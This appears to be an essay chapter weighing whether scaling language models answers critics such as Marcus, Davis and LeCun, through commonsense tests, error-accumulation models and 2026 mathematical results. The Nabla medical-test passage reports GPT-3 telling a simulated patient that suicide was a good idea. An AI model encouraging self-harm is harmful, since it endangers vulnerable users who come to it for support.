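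Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 stitched together variations on text it had seen. They said it wrote "You are now dead" because such words often follow a passage about someone who can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway. They concluded that the extra scale had helped "but only a bit". They wrote that GPT-3 had a hundred times more input data than GPT-2, but by their own figure it had 450 gigabytes, about 11 times as much. The number of parameters had grown a hundredfold.

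Marcus and Davis published the complete results separately in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), where they explain that they designed the prompts to be hard. They first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out any that the game answered reasonably, without recording how many. Summers-Stay then ran 157 tests, including near duplicates, trying most prompts at two settings, one that always took the most likely next token and one that allowed some randomness. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless".

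They were right about that, because a set chosen this way can show that GPT-3 makes certain mistakes but not how often. The article is more misleading than the full results because it prints only one success, from a reworded prompt. For at least two of the article's six examples, GPT-3 gave an acceptable answer to the same prompt at the other setting, including a suggestion to take the dining table apart.

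The full results also contain better evidence for Marcus and Davis's explanation than the article does. They also tried the cranberry juice with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. At the first setting, the drinker ended up in the hospital each time, which they scored as a success. But the grape juice killed the drinker. If GPT-3 predicted harm whatever went into the glass, the three successes may show no more understanding than the failure. Comparing prompts that differ in one ingredient reveals this in a way that a list of funny mistakes can't, much as HANS did for BERT.

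### Branwen's retests and the choice of prompt

Other people had already tried Marcus's GPT-2 questions on GPT-3. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, describes putting some of them to GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, in an imagined conversation with Stephen Hawking, and reports that it handled all of them well. That assessment was generous, because "Hawking" first said that three plates with one cookie each made eight cookies, and the right answer came in the questioner's next line, which GPT-3 also wrote. The post adds that Branwen had done the same retests more thoroughly, with the same results.

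Gwern Branwen (2020), in *GPT-3*, argued from such experiments that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge but not that it lacks it. He compared this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident. In his view, a tester should therefore try several prompts before concluding that a model can't do something. He also criticized using AI Dungeon as a filter, because its owners had trained the model further on adventure stories. GPT-3 itself solved about half of the prompts that the game had failed.

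Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. They reported that GPT-3 called the grape juice safe when they reworded the question as a choice between "dangerous" and "safe", but they objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. A random guess between two options would also have been right half the time. Branwen's rule is sensible for finding out what a model has learned, provided that a lucky guess is unlikely, but it is little use to someone who has to act on an answer and doesn't already know whether it is right.

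### Alexander's prediction

In his June 2022 post *My Bet*, Alexander based a forecast on the retests. He described a cycle in which Marcus shows that a new model fails at easy tasks, a bigger model then does those tasks, and critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander gave the latest GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one scores. It also got four and a half of the six from the Technology Review article, with half credit for an answer in which the lawyer still wore the bathing suit but knew that it was inappropriate. He expected that a model that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would also avoid the mistakes of the image generator DALL-E 2.

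The first result is good evidence of progress. GPT-2 got only about a fifth of such questions right on Marcus's benchmark, so on a second try it might have got two of the nine. The second result is much weaker evidence. A model with a random 50% chance of answering any prompt correctly will get about half right when retested on only the prompts it failed, even if it hasn't improved. Alexander's four and a half out of six is only slightly better than that.

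The newer GPT-3 was also an odd choice for an argument about size. Alexander called it bigger, but OpenAI never said so, and had clearly changed the training by using people's instructions and judgments of answers. Another worry was that OpenAI might be correcting errors that critics had made famous. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a blog post from March, reports that a question about Donald Trump's tweets, which had once produced absurd answers about krill and corn prices, now got the same sensible reply every time. Alexander had checked for such corrections by also trying a similar question for each of Marcus's prompts, and he found no sign of them.

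Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because the models still had no cognitive models of the world. He predicted that individual errors would go away and that he and Davis would easily find new ones. He reported that Davis had just found one using "Let's think step by step", a phrase known to improve GPT-3's reasoning. Davis asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and GPT-3's response was that burying it would take a few hours and that a new cow would take nine months to be born.

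Davis and Marcus then reran the whole set and published the results in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). They report 40 successes in 80 prompts, or 50 percent, up from 45 percent in 2020. They found the new answers less bizarre and the errors subtler, but some answers had become worse. For example, if six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven. GPT-3 got this right in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

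The rerun was fairer than Alexander's retest because it included the earlier successes, but it is also weak evidence. Each of the 80 prompts got only one, partly random answer, so chance could easily explain a five-point difference or a changed answer about frogs. The rerun could also easily have missed a real improvement of 10 or 15 points.

### Pinker and Aaronson

The psychologist Steven Pinker took Marcus's side that summer, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. Pinker separated the question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the question of whether enlarging such models is a good way to build AI. He read the Marcus and Davis prompts as evidence on the first question. Like Linzen, he also pointed out that such models need much more text than children do.

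Pinker's distinction between engineering and theories of the human mind helps Marcus, because bigger models could stop making mistakes and still be poor theories of the mind. It also limits what Marcus can claim, because a poor theory of the mind can still be good engineering, just as an airplane flies despite being a poor theory of a bird. Pinker doubted that scale would remove the mistakes, but he admitted that his intuitions about what these networks could do had already been proved wrong. Aaronson was more impressed by GPT-3's abilities than by its mistakes.

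Pinker wrote that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or draft a legal brief except to show that it could fake one, and he attributed this to the program's inability to represent what its user intends. Within a year, people were using ChatGPT for both. Pinker can still say that the program has no intentions, but this hasn't stopped people from finding it useful.

### What could decide between them

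Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find "lots of examples" of failed reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

The bet could not have shown whether Marcus or Alexander was right. Two testers who try 400 prompts in a day will find 200 failures if a model fails half of them. If a later model fails one in a hundred, they will still find four, or more if they are good at choosing hard prompts, and four glaring errors are enough for a good article. The important quantity is the failure rate, which neither Marcus's search for errors nor Alexander's retesting of old ones can measure.

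A commenter on another LessWrong post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), suggested a better test. If some kinds of problem will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark on which successive models do badly. To be fair to both sides, its designers would have to write new questions every year by the same method, without first checking which ones the models fail. They would also need to ask each question several times and give the same questions to people. Alexander tried a small version of the last step by putting Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who few people would say has no model of the world. The child scored 73 percent and GPT-3 scored 63 percent.

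If error rates on such a test leveled off well above the human rate while models kept growing, Marcus would have strong evidence that scale is insufficient. If they fell to the human rate, he would be wrong about capability. He might still say that the systems lacked cognitive models, but his prediction that this lack would make them unreliable would have failed. In his reply to Alexander, he came close to accepting such a test, writing that he could retire if large language models without symbolic help ever stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world.

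Researchers can also look inside a network for the record that Marcus says is missing. For the dry-cleaning prompt, they would look for something that represents the location of the clothes, changes when the clothes move in the story, and changes the network's answer when researchers edit it directly. Finding this in a network that wasn't designed to have it would count against the case for building it in, even if the network sometimes got the location wrong.

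### Marcus's predictions and wagers to 2026

Marcus would probably have won his bet on GPT-4, although the model did very well on his old questions. "GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs" reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post. Commenters pointed out that the prompts had been online for years and were probably in the training data, but one commenter rephrased a couple of the prompts and got equally good answers. Marcus soon posted new failures, in which GPT-4 miscounted the words and letters in a sentence. Several commenters blamed these on the way text is split into tokens, which hides individual letters from the model.

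His forecasts of continuing flaws have generally held up. In December 2022, he correctly predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and reason unreliably, and that it would not be artificial general intelligence (AGI). In March 2024, he correctly predicted that the year would bring several more models at GPT-4's level, a price war and no robust cure for invented facts. His prediction that there would be no massive advance that year is more debatable, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September. These predictions were fairly safe, since one persistent flaw is enough to make most of them true.

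Marcus has been less accurate when he has named a particular obstacle. In March 2022, he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and the next month he identified the wall as compositionality, the ability to combine parts into a correct whole. In a tweet preserved in *Gary Marcus*, an index of Alexander's posts, he complained that an image generator could not reliably draw even a red cube and a blue cube. Alexander's original bet, with a reader called Vitor, tested much the same thing. A model had until June 2025 to draw scenes such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander claimed victory too early, in 2022, and had to retract the claim, but OpenAI's GPT-4o won him the bet in 2025. The result counts against Marcus's claim about compositionality, but it doesn't show that size alone solved the problem, because GPT-4o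 produced images in a different way from DALL-E 2.

By then critics were complaining that Marcus had lost track of what the models could do. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, quotes his Twitter profile, "Warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out". The post replies that scaling would run out at some point but clearly hadn't yet. One commenter added that Marcus was willing to admit a mistake if the person pointing it out didn't attack him.

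His largest wagers are about AGI, and he has written down what would count. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet on five tasks that he and Davis had chosen:

- follow a film and explain what is going on in it
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
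- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Musk never took the bet, which he would have won if AI could do three of the tasks by 2029. In late 2026, the tasks involving novels, code and proofs look far easier than they did in 2022, but the cooking task still looks hard.

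Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus in December 2024. It lists ten tasks, including versions of four from the Musk list and writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Marcus is plainly setting a higher standard than he did with the grape juice example, though he can fairly answer that people now claim more for AI.

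## Yann LeCun's case against relying on text

LeCun wanted less built into machines than Marcus did, and he had spent much of his career promoting the kind of learning that produced GPT-3. He built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). According to Marcus in The Gradient, one of LeCun's reasons for dismissing GPT-2's counting errors in October 2019 was that nobody had specifically trained the network on numbers.

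LeCun had long argued for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled data by predicting missing parts of it. Predicting the next word is one form of this. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called language models an "incredibly impressive demonstration" of the method. He also said that around the time of GPT-2, it came as a surprise that these models understood more about language as developers made them bigger. He thus accepted that scale increases capability, but he denied that a system could reach human-level intelligence by learning mainly from text.

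### The 2020 post and the Nabla test

On October 27, 2020, LeCun wrote on Facebook that GPT-3 was "not very good" at answering questions or holding a conversation, and that other approaches did better. According to The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020), he compared scaling up language models to "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon", arguing that such airplanes might set altitude records but that getting to the moon takes a completely different approach.

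The comparison is hard to test without knowing what counts as the moon, because it allows for any number of new records. LeCun's examples in 2024 were a car that learns to drive in about 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, and a robot that learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go, as a 10-year-old can.

As evidence against GPT-3, LeCun cited a test by Nabla, a medical technology company that two of his former Facebook colleagues had cofounded. *Doctor GPT-3*, by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, describes the test and thanks LeCun for reading drafts. Nabla tried the model on six tasks: booking appointments, checking insurance, mental health support, medical documentation, answering doctors' questions and diagnosis.

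*GPT-3 Is No MD* reports that GPT-3 offered a 7 p.m. appointment to a patient whose limit was 6 p.m. It found the charge for an X-ray in a four-page table of insurance benefits, but couldn't add up the charges for several exams. It told a pretend patient that suicide was a good idea. In one diagnosis it ignored a girl's fever and mentioned a rash that she didn't have. In another it recommended some stretches and missed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

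Riera and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near ready to help in medicine, although they thought its small talk might help exhausted doctors. Their warning was sensible, and OpenAI itself listed diagnosis as an unsupported use. The test is much weaker evidence for LeCun's claim about scaling, because it consists of individual conversations with no success rates, and GPT-3 gave contradictory answers to the same input at a high randomness setting. Riera and colleagues also expected language models to improve "at a fast pace".

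### How much a child sees

LeCun's argument was about physical knowledge. He thought text contained too little information, whereas Bender and Koller relied on a definition of meaning. He also thought intelligence needs some grounding, though a simulated world might provide it. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had taken a similar view in 2020.

To show this, LeCun often compares the text that a large model trains on with what a child has seen by the age of four, after about 16,000 waking hours. He gave one version of the comparison in the 2024 interview. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report from November 30, 2026, gives another.

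| | March 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 20 to 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Flow through the optic nerve | 20 megabytes per second | 2 megabytes per second |
| What the child has seen | About 10¹⁵ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child compared with model | 50 times as much | About the same |

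In LeCun's newer comparison, a child no longer takes in more data than a language model, mostly because he now puts the flow through the optic nerve at a tenth of his earlier figure. He still concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI, so his conclusion can't depend much on the ratio between the two amounts.

Counting bytes is a poor way to measure knowledge. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain more knowledge than a byte of video. LeCun agreed, but replied that self-supervised learning works better on redundant data because redundancy lets a network find structure. This is a good reason to expect machines to learn a lot from video, but it doesn't show that text lacks the knowledge. Children born blind learn how objects behave without sight, though LeCun could point out that touch, by his estimate, supplies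 data at a similar rate.

His other reason was that people don't write down what everybody already knows. Fridman thought such knowledge would show up indirectly. If someone knocks over a cup and a friend makes fun of them, the joke implies that cups fall, and a trillion such jokes might be enough to infer how gravity works. LeCun replied that most of what babies learn about the world is not in text.

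### The object on the table

LeCun had given an example on the same podcast in January 2022. If you push a table with an object on it, the object moves too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would therefore never learn it.

ChatGPT came out that November and could answer the question, as later models routinely do. Its first version had learned only from text, including people's written feedback, and most of that text was older than the interview, so it probably didn't get the answer from LeCun. He may also have been wrong about what people write, since physics textbooks often describe crates on moving trucks.

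By 2024 LeCun's claim was narrower. He granted that a model trained on text could learn that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, but said there were "probably more complex scenarios" it could not judge. This is weaker than his 2022 position because he no longer named a question that a model would get wrong.

LeCun's argument was stronger for physical skills. A language model can list the steps of a trip to Paris, but no verbal description is detailed enough to control the muscles of someone getting up from a chair. A model that knows what happens to an object on a moving table might still be unable to move a table without spilling the drinks on it. The table example refutes his claim that text lacks a basic physical fact, but it does not show whether text can teach a robot to act.

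### Whether errors accumulate

LeCun's second argument is about how language models write. Each new token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is always e, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still good is

P(good) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004 percent chance. LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake.

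In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions with a very simple task. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. A model with 32 billion parameters was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake had fallen below half. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

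The errors were not independent. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, and the effect was no smaller in larger models. LeCun's formula therefore overestimated the accuracy of models that answer directly.

But earlier mistakes did not affect models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not do four additions in one turn. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, did over 100, and GPT-5 did over 2,100. Writing far more tokens before answering makes these models more reliable, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts.

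The formula can also support an argument for scale. The number of steps a model can complete with a 50 percent chance of success is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy on each step. At 99 percent accuracy this gives 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it gives 693. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show on an ordinary benchmark, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

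*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which analyzes how output gets worse with length, still starts from the assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That is reasonable if every token has to match a reference text, but wrong for a model that fixes a mistake in its working before giving an answer.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, also criticize the formula, but for treating all tokens alike. They cite a measurement in which only about 9 percent of tokens depended on distant context, and argue that errors matter mainly on those. If only the 90 such tokens in a 1,000-token answer count, and each has a 1 percent error rate, the chance of a good answer rises from 0.004 percent to 40 percent. But if the share stays at 9 percent, a 10,000-token answer has 900 of them and the chance falls to about 0.01 percent, so the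 decline is slower but still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this only by assuming that the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text, which they have not measured.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a problem that may be more serious than accumulating errors. They note that a separate program could check each of a model's steps and go back after a mistake, if the model predicts single steps well. But they show that training can prevent the model from learning to do so. In their puzzle, several paths lead out from a central point and only one reaches the goal. The model gets a list of all the connections and has to write out the right path. The easy solution is to start at the goal and trace the path backward.

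During training, however, the model sees the correct path up to each point. For every step after the first, it can look up the one connection that continues the path, without using the goal. It learns this shortcut and never learns to choose the first step, which is the only hard one. Both a transformer and Mamba, a newer architecture, failed at new puzzles of the same kind they had trained on. Training the model to predict several tokens at once solved the problem in some settings. The failure supports LeCun's worry about planning better than his own formula does, though Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the puzzle to expose the fault. They attribute the failure to the training method rather than to generating text one word at a time.

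### Planning with a world model

LeCun also objected that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question is. In 2024 he expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of existing language models. Reasoning models arrived six months later. They spend more computation on harder problems by writing more tokens, one at a time. LeCun was right that models needed to vary their computation this way, but they did not need the new design he expected, at least for problems that one can work through in words.

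For the physical world, he wanted a system that takes its estimate of the current state s and a possible action a, and predicts the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

A system with such a world model can simulate sequences of actions and choose the one that ends closest to its goal. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, using equations that people wrote, but LeCun wanted machines to learn f by watching the world.

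LeCun (2022) set out the plan in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he described as a position paper rather than a technical one. The plan combines a world model that the system can configure for each task, built-in motivations that drive behavior, and a learning method called the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun said he had focused on video because "if we can do video, we can do everything", but that video turned out to be much harder than text. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. His team at Facebook spent about ten years training networks to predict missing pixels, and the networks did not learn good representations of images. He proposed the joint embedding predictive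 architecture (JEPA) in response to these failures.

A JEPA predicts a summary instead of the pixels. One network, the encoder, summarizes a complete image or video as a list of numbers. A nearly identical encoder does the same for a copy with parts missing, and a third network tries to predict the first list from the second. If a car drives past trees on a windy day, the summary can record that the leaves are moving without recording where each leaf is. The encoders could produce the same numbers for everything, which would make prediction perfect but useless, and researchers have several ways to prevent this. By 2024, a video version could recognize actions fairly accurately, and early results suggested that it could also tell when a video showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing.

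LeCun's favorite example of planning is a trip from his New York office to Paris. The trip breaks down into getting to the airport and catching a plane. Getting to the airport breaks down into smaller steps, such as finding a taxi, and eventually into getting up from a chair. He admitted that nobody knew how to train a system to learn all these levels. Like the scaling hypothesis before GPT-3, his proposal had an attractive argument but no working example.

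### AMI Labs and LeCun's position in 2026

According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, formerly Facebook, after 12 years. His new company, AMI Labs (short for advanced machine intelligence), builds world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion.

LeCun has become blunter about language models. Brown University (2026) quotes him in an April lecture calling the expectation that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". But he has also conceded more about what they can do. In 2024 he said that they "can't really reason". IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that they do very well at programming and mathematics, because these involve predictable sequences. That explanation is doubtful, since a new proof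 is not very predictable. A better one may be that computers can check code and proofs, which gives developers a reliable way to reward correct work.

In Seoul, LeCun again drew his evidence from the physical world. He said that no company has a robot that can do a job without being trained for it, or a car that can drive itself everywhere, while a teenager learns to drive in hours. Driverless taxis do carry passengers in some cities, but they needed vastly more practice than a teenager, so his point about learning speed still holds.

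Developers now train most leading systems on images and with rewards as well as on text. But in 2024 LeCun called the existing ways of adding vision to language models "hacks" and said that researchers were using language as a crutch. He thought machines should first learn how the world works, as cats do, and add language later. His remaining disagreement with the big laboratories is therefore largely about the order and method of learning, and the airplane comparison overstates its extent.

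LeCun's own approach has produced mixed results. Tech Times reported in June that research from his circle had found current models still brittle. On October 29, he and Randall Balestriero released a study. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, they say it shows that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If that holds up, it supports his view that the kind of data can matter more than scale. He has yet to show that such a model can learn to drive in 20 hours or fill a dishwasher.

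## Whether later systems vindicate scale or its critics

The AI systems of 2026 can do far more than most skeptics of 2020 expected. Believers in scale and their critics now disagree mainly about why. GPT-3 was a single network that learned to predict the next word. Its successors started with the same kind of training, as far as their developers have disclosed, but the developers then trained them in other ways and connected them to other software. Believers can say that these extra steps only draw out what a large network has already learned, while critics can say that developers took them because scale was not enough.

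### What developers added after GPT-3

To make a model follow instructions, developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. This uses the same loss as pretraining and changes only the text. Training on human feedback instead aims to produce answers that people prefer. People compare two answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second network scores highly. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) notes that this can take thousands of people, whose cost limits how far developers can extend it.

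Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no human judges. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program marks each attempt by comparing it with a known answer or by running tests. Training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This is how reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 learned to work through problems.

Developers added code mostly as more training text. For images, they typically add a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, which the transformer processes alongside the tokens. With tools, ordinary software does part of the work. The model writes a request in an agreed format, a program such as a calculator or search engine carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input. Some models also operate a computer directly. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can fill out online forms and test software, and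 that it scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

| Addition | Had a critic asked for it by 2020? | Does it extend GPT-3's approach? |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Not as a remedy, though Linzen wanted models that need little instruction for a new task | Yes, with specially written text |
| Human feedback | No, though Bender and Koller exempted models with further training on tasks | Partly, since the training signal is new |
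| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | No, and Marcus doubted that training of the kind used for Go would work on open-ended problems | Partly, since the signal is new but the method can use ever more computation |
| Code | No | Yes, as training text |
| Images | Yes, Bisk and colleagues and LeCun wanted learning from more than text | Partly, since the data is new but the transformer remains |
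| Tools | In part, since Marcus wanted neural networks joined to symbolic programs | No, because other software does some of the work |

Critics can take some credit for the images and tools that developers added to later systems. But GPT-3's developers, who were enthusiastic about scale, had also suggested using images, human judgments and reinforcement learning, so these additions don't show which camp was right.

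### The best case for scale

Most of the additions to later systems give a general learner more data or let it use more computation, without building in a theory of language or the mind. Sutton had recommended learning and search, and a model that learns from thousands of graded attempts at a problem does a good deal of both.

Branwen also predicted many of them. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* expected OpenAI's early programming and instruction-following models to keep improving, and said there was more to gain from having models write out their reasoning. More tentatively, it suggested that automated theorem proving "may be near a phase transition", because language models had become good at code, had absorbed mathematics from text, and could be combined with search and growing amounts of computation.

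On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how closely one can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it as millions of lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

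Claude is a general-purpose system that also writes software and answers email. If one system can do all this, engineers did not need to design a separate reasoning module for number theory. An earlier attempt to resolve the Riemann hypothesis strengthens the point, because Claude failed but found something new about the zeta function, which the hypothesis describes. Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians then examined the work, while Claude and another employee translated the result into Lean, a proof checker. The formal version came after the discovery, so the proof checker does not seem to have made the discovery possible.

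All this supports a looser claim than the strong scaling hypothesis, because people had to invent the feedback methods and decide which problems to reward. The weak version, which involves a series of inventions, fits this better. But the inventions so far look more like new ways to train a network than separate modules of a brain.

### Proof checkers as the symbols Marcus wanted

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had found it alone, pointing out that Alpöge had guided the work for months. He also stressed how much the proof relied on Lean, which he described as special-purpose symbolic AI, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had written for Lean.

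This is a good argument, and its best point may be the one about Mathlib, a library that people built by hand. Mathlib is the kind of large store of abstract knowledge that Marcus asked for in 2020, and other fields have nothing like it. Marcus doubts that the method will carry over to medicine, business or robotics, where no program can certify an answer. He says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

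Marcus's other objections are weaker. Human guidance bears on whether AI can do research alone, but not on whether the AI's part came from scale or from symbols. Alpöge himself said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. Marcus also called the proof hardly elegant at 250,000 pages. Three days later a version of 76,000 lines appeared, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks.

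Marcus compared the achievement to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he described as brute force that didn't generalize to much else. Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, Claude does many other things. The comparison is also an odd choice for a critic of scale, because the same match is Sutton's leading example of computation defeating built-in knowledge.

Lean's contribution depends on when it was used. If Claude wrote the proof and Lean only checked it afterward, Lean gave people a reason to trust the result but didn't help find it. If Claude submitted one step at a time and changed its approach when Lean rejected a step, Lean helped find the proof. Lean could also have contributed before Claude saw the problem, by grading millions of practice proofs during training. The network would then have learned from a symbolic program, even if it later worked without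 one. This third role is hard to fit into either camp's account, because the reward comes from a symbolic program while the skill is stored in the network's parameters.

Marcus has asked which of these happened in another case. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI did not disclose the architecture, the training, the failure rate, or whether the model wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. He concluded that the system could be a real step toward general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and machine-made training data. This conclusion is more careful than his reading of the Riemann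 proof, and is probably the better way to read both results.

### Symbols that a network writes for itself

A month earlier, Marcus had claimed a more direct victory. ARC-AGI-3 tests players in unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules they have to work out. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than people on 96 percent of the levels and built the most precise symbolic model of new environments the organization had seen. In one environment, GPT-6 Astra recorded the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and worked out which control did what. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models, but added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

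Those notes look like the cognitive models Marcus wanted in 2020, and they are good evidence that such records are useful for unfamiliar problems. But the notes alone don't show that OpenAI's engineers built the machinery for them, as Marcus wanted. If Astra learned to keep notes because doing so led to more rewards in training, a believer in scale would welcome that outcome.

The software around the model also affected its score. Astra scored 63 percent on the test in the ordinary setup and 99 percent with a different harness, the program that connects a model to its test. Because the harness can make this much difference, no score can safely be read as a measure of the network alone.

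Marcus had made a similar argument in July 2024 in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, where he took Google DeepMind's mathematics systems as a sign that AI would combine neural networks with symbols. This was a sound reading, since AlphaProof pairs a trained network with Lean, and it has held up well in mathematics. He also predicted in the post that generative AI "will soon flame out", which hasn't happened.

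One difficulty with the critics' case is that "neurosymbolic" is such a broad term. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue against the view that "scaling is all you need" and describe their own approach as a "broad church". If that includes a chatbot that uses a calculator, it includes nearly every current system, and the success of those systems can't be evidence against Marcus. The claim becomes testable when its proponents specify which symbolic part a system depends on and how much worse the system would perform without it.

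In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a small study in which a planning system by Timothy Duggan and colleagues used nearly a hundred times less energy than the language models it was compared with. The task required exactly correct answers, and the system was built for it. Marcus grants that people want a general system that can work out which tools a problem needs.

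In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, that uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in each puzzle, and it got 13 percent of the public puzzles right at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.5 percent on the contest's leaderboard, which they report was better than either part alone. This is the kind of evidence Marcus needs, because it shows what a symbolic part adds to a particular network. But the contest limits the hardware, so the result doesn't show whether a much larger network would still benefit.

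### Work that no program can mark

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own work, and the results give some support to Marcus's doubts about tasks without checkable answers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a colleague, Anson Ho, tested AI on his own tasks in February and it failed all of them. The group then put together a larger set of regular jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to find the relevant background and use the right tools, and graders hold its work to the standard they would expect from an employee. In October the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

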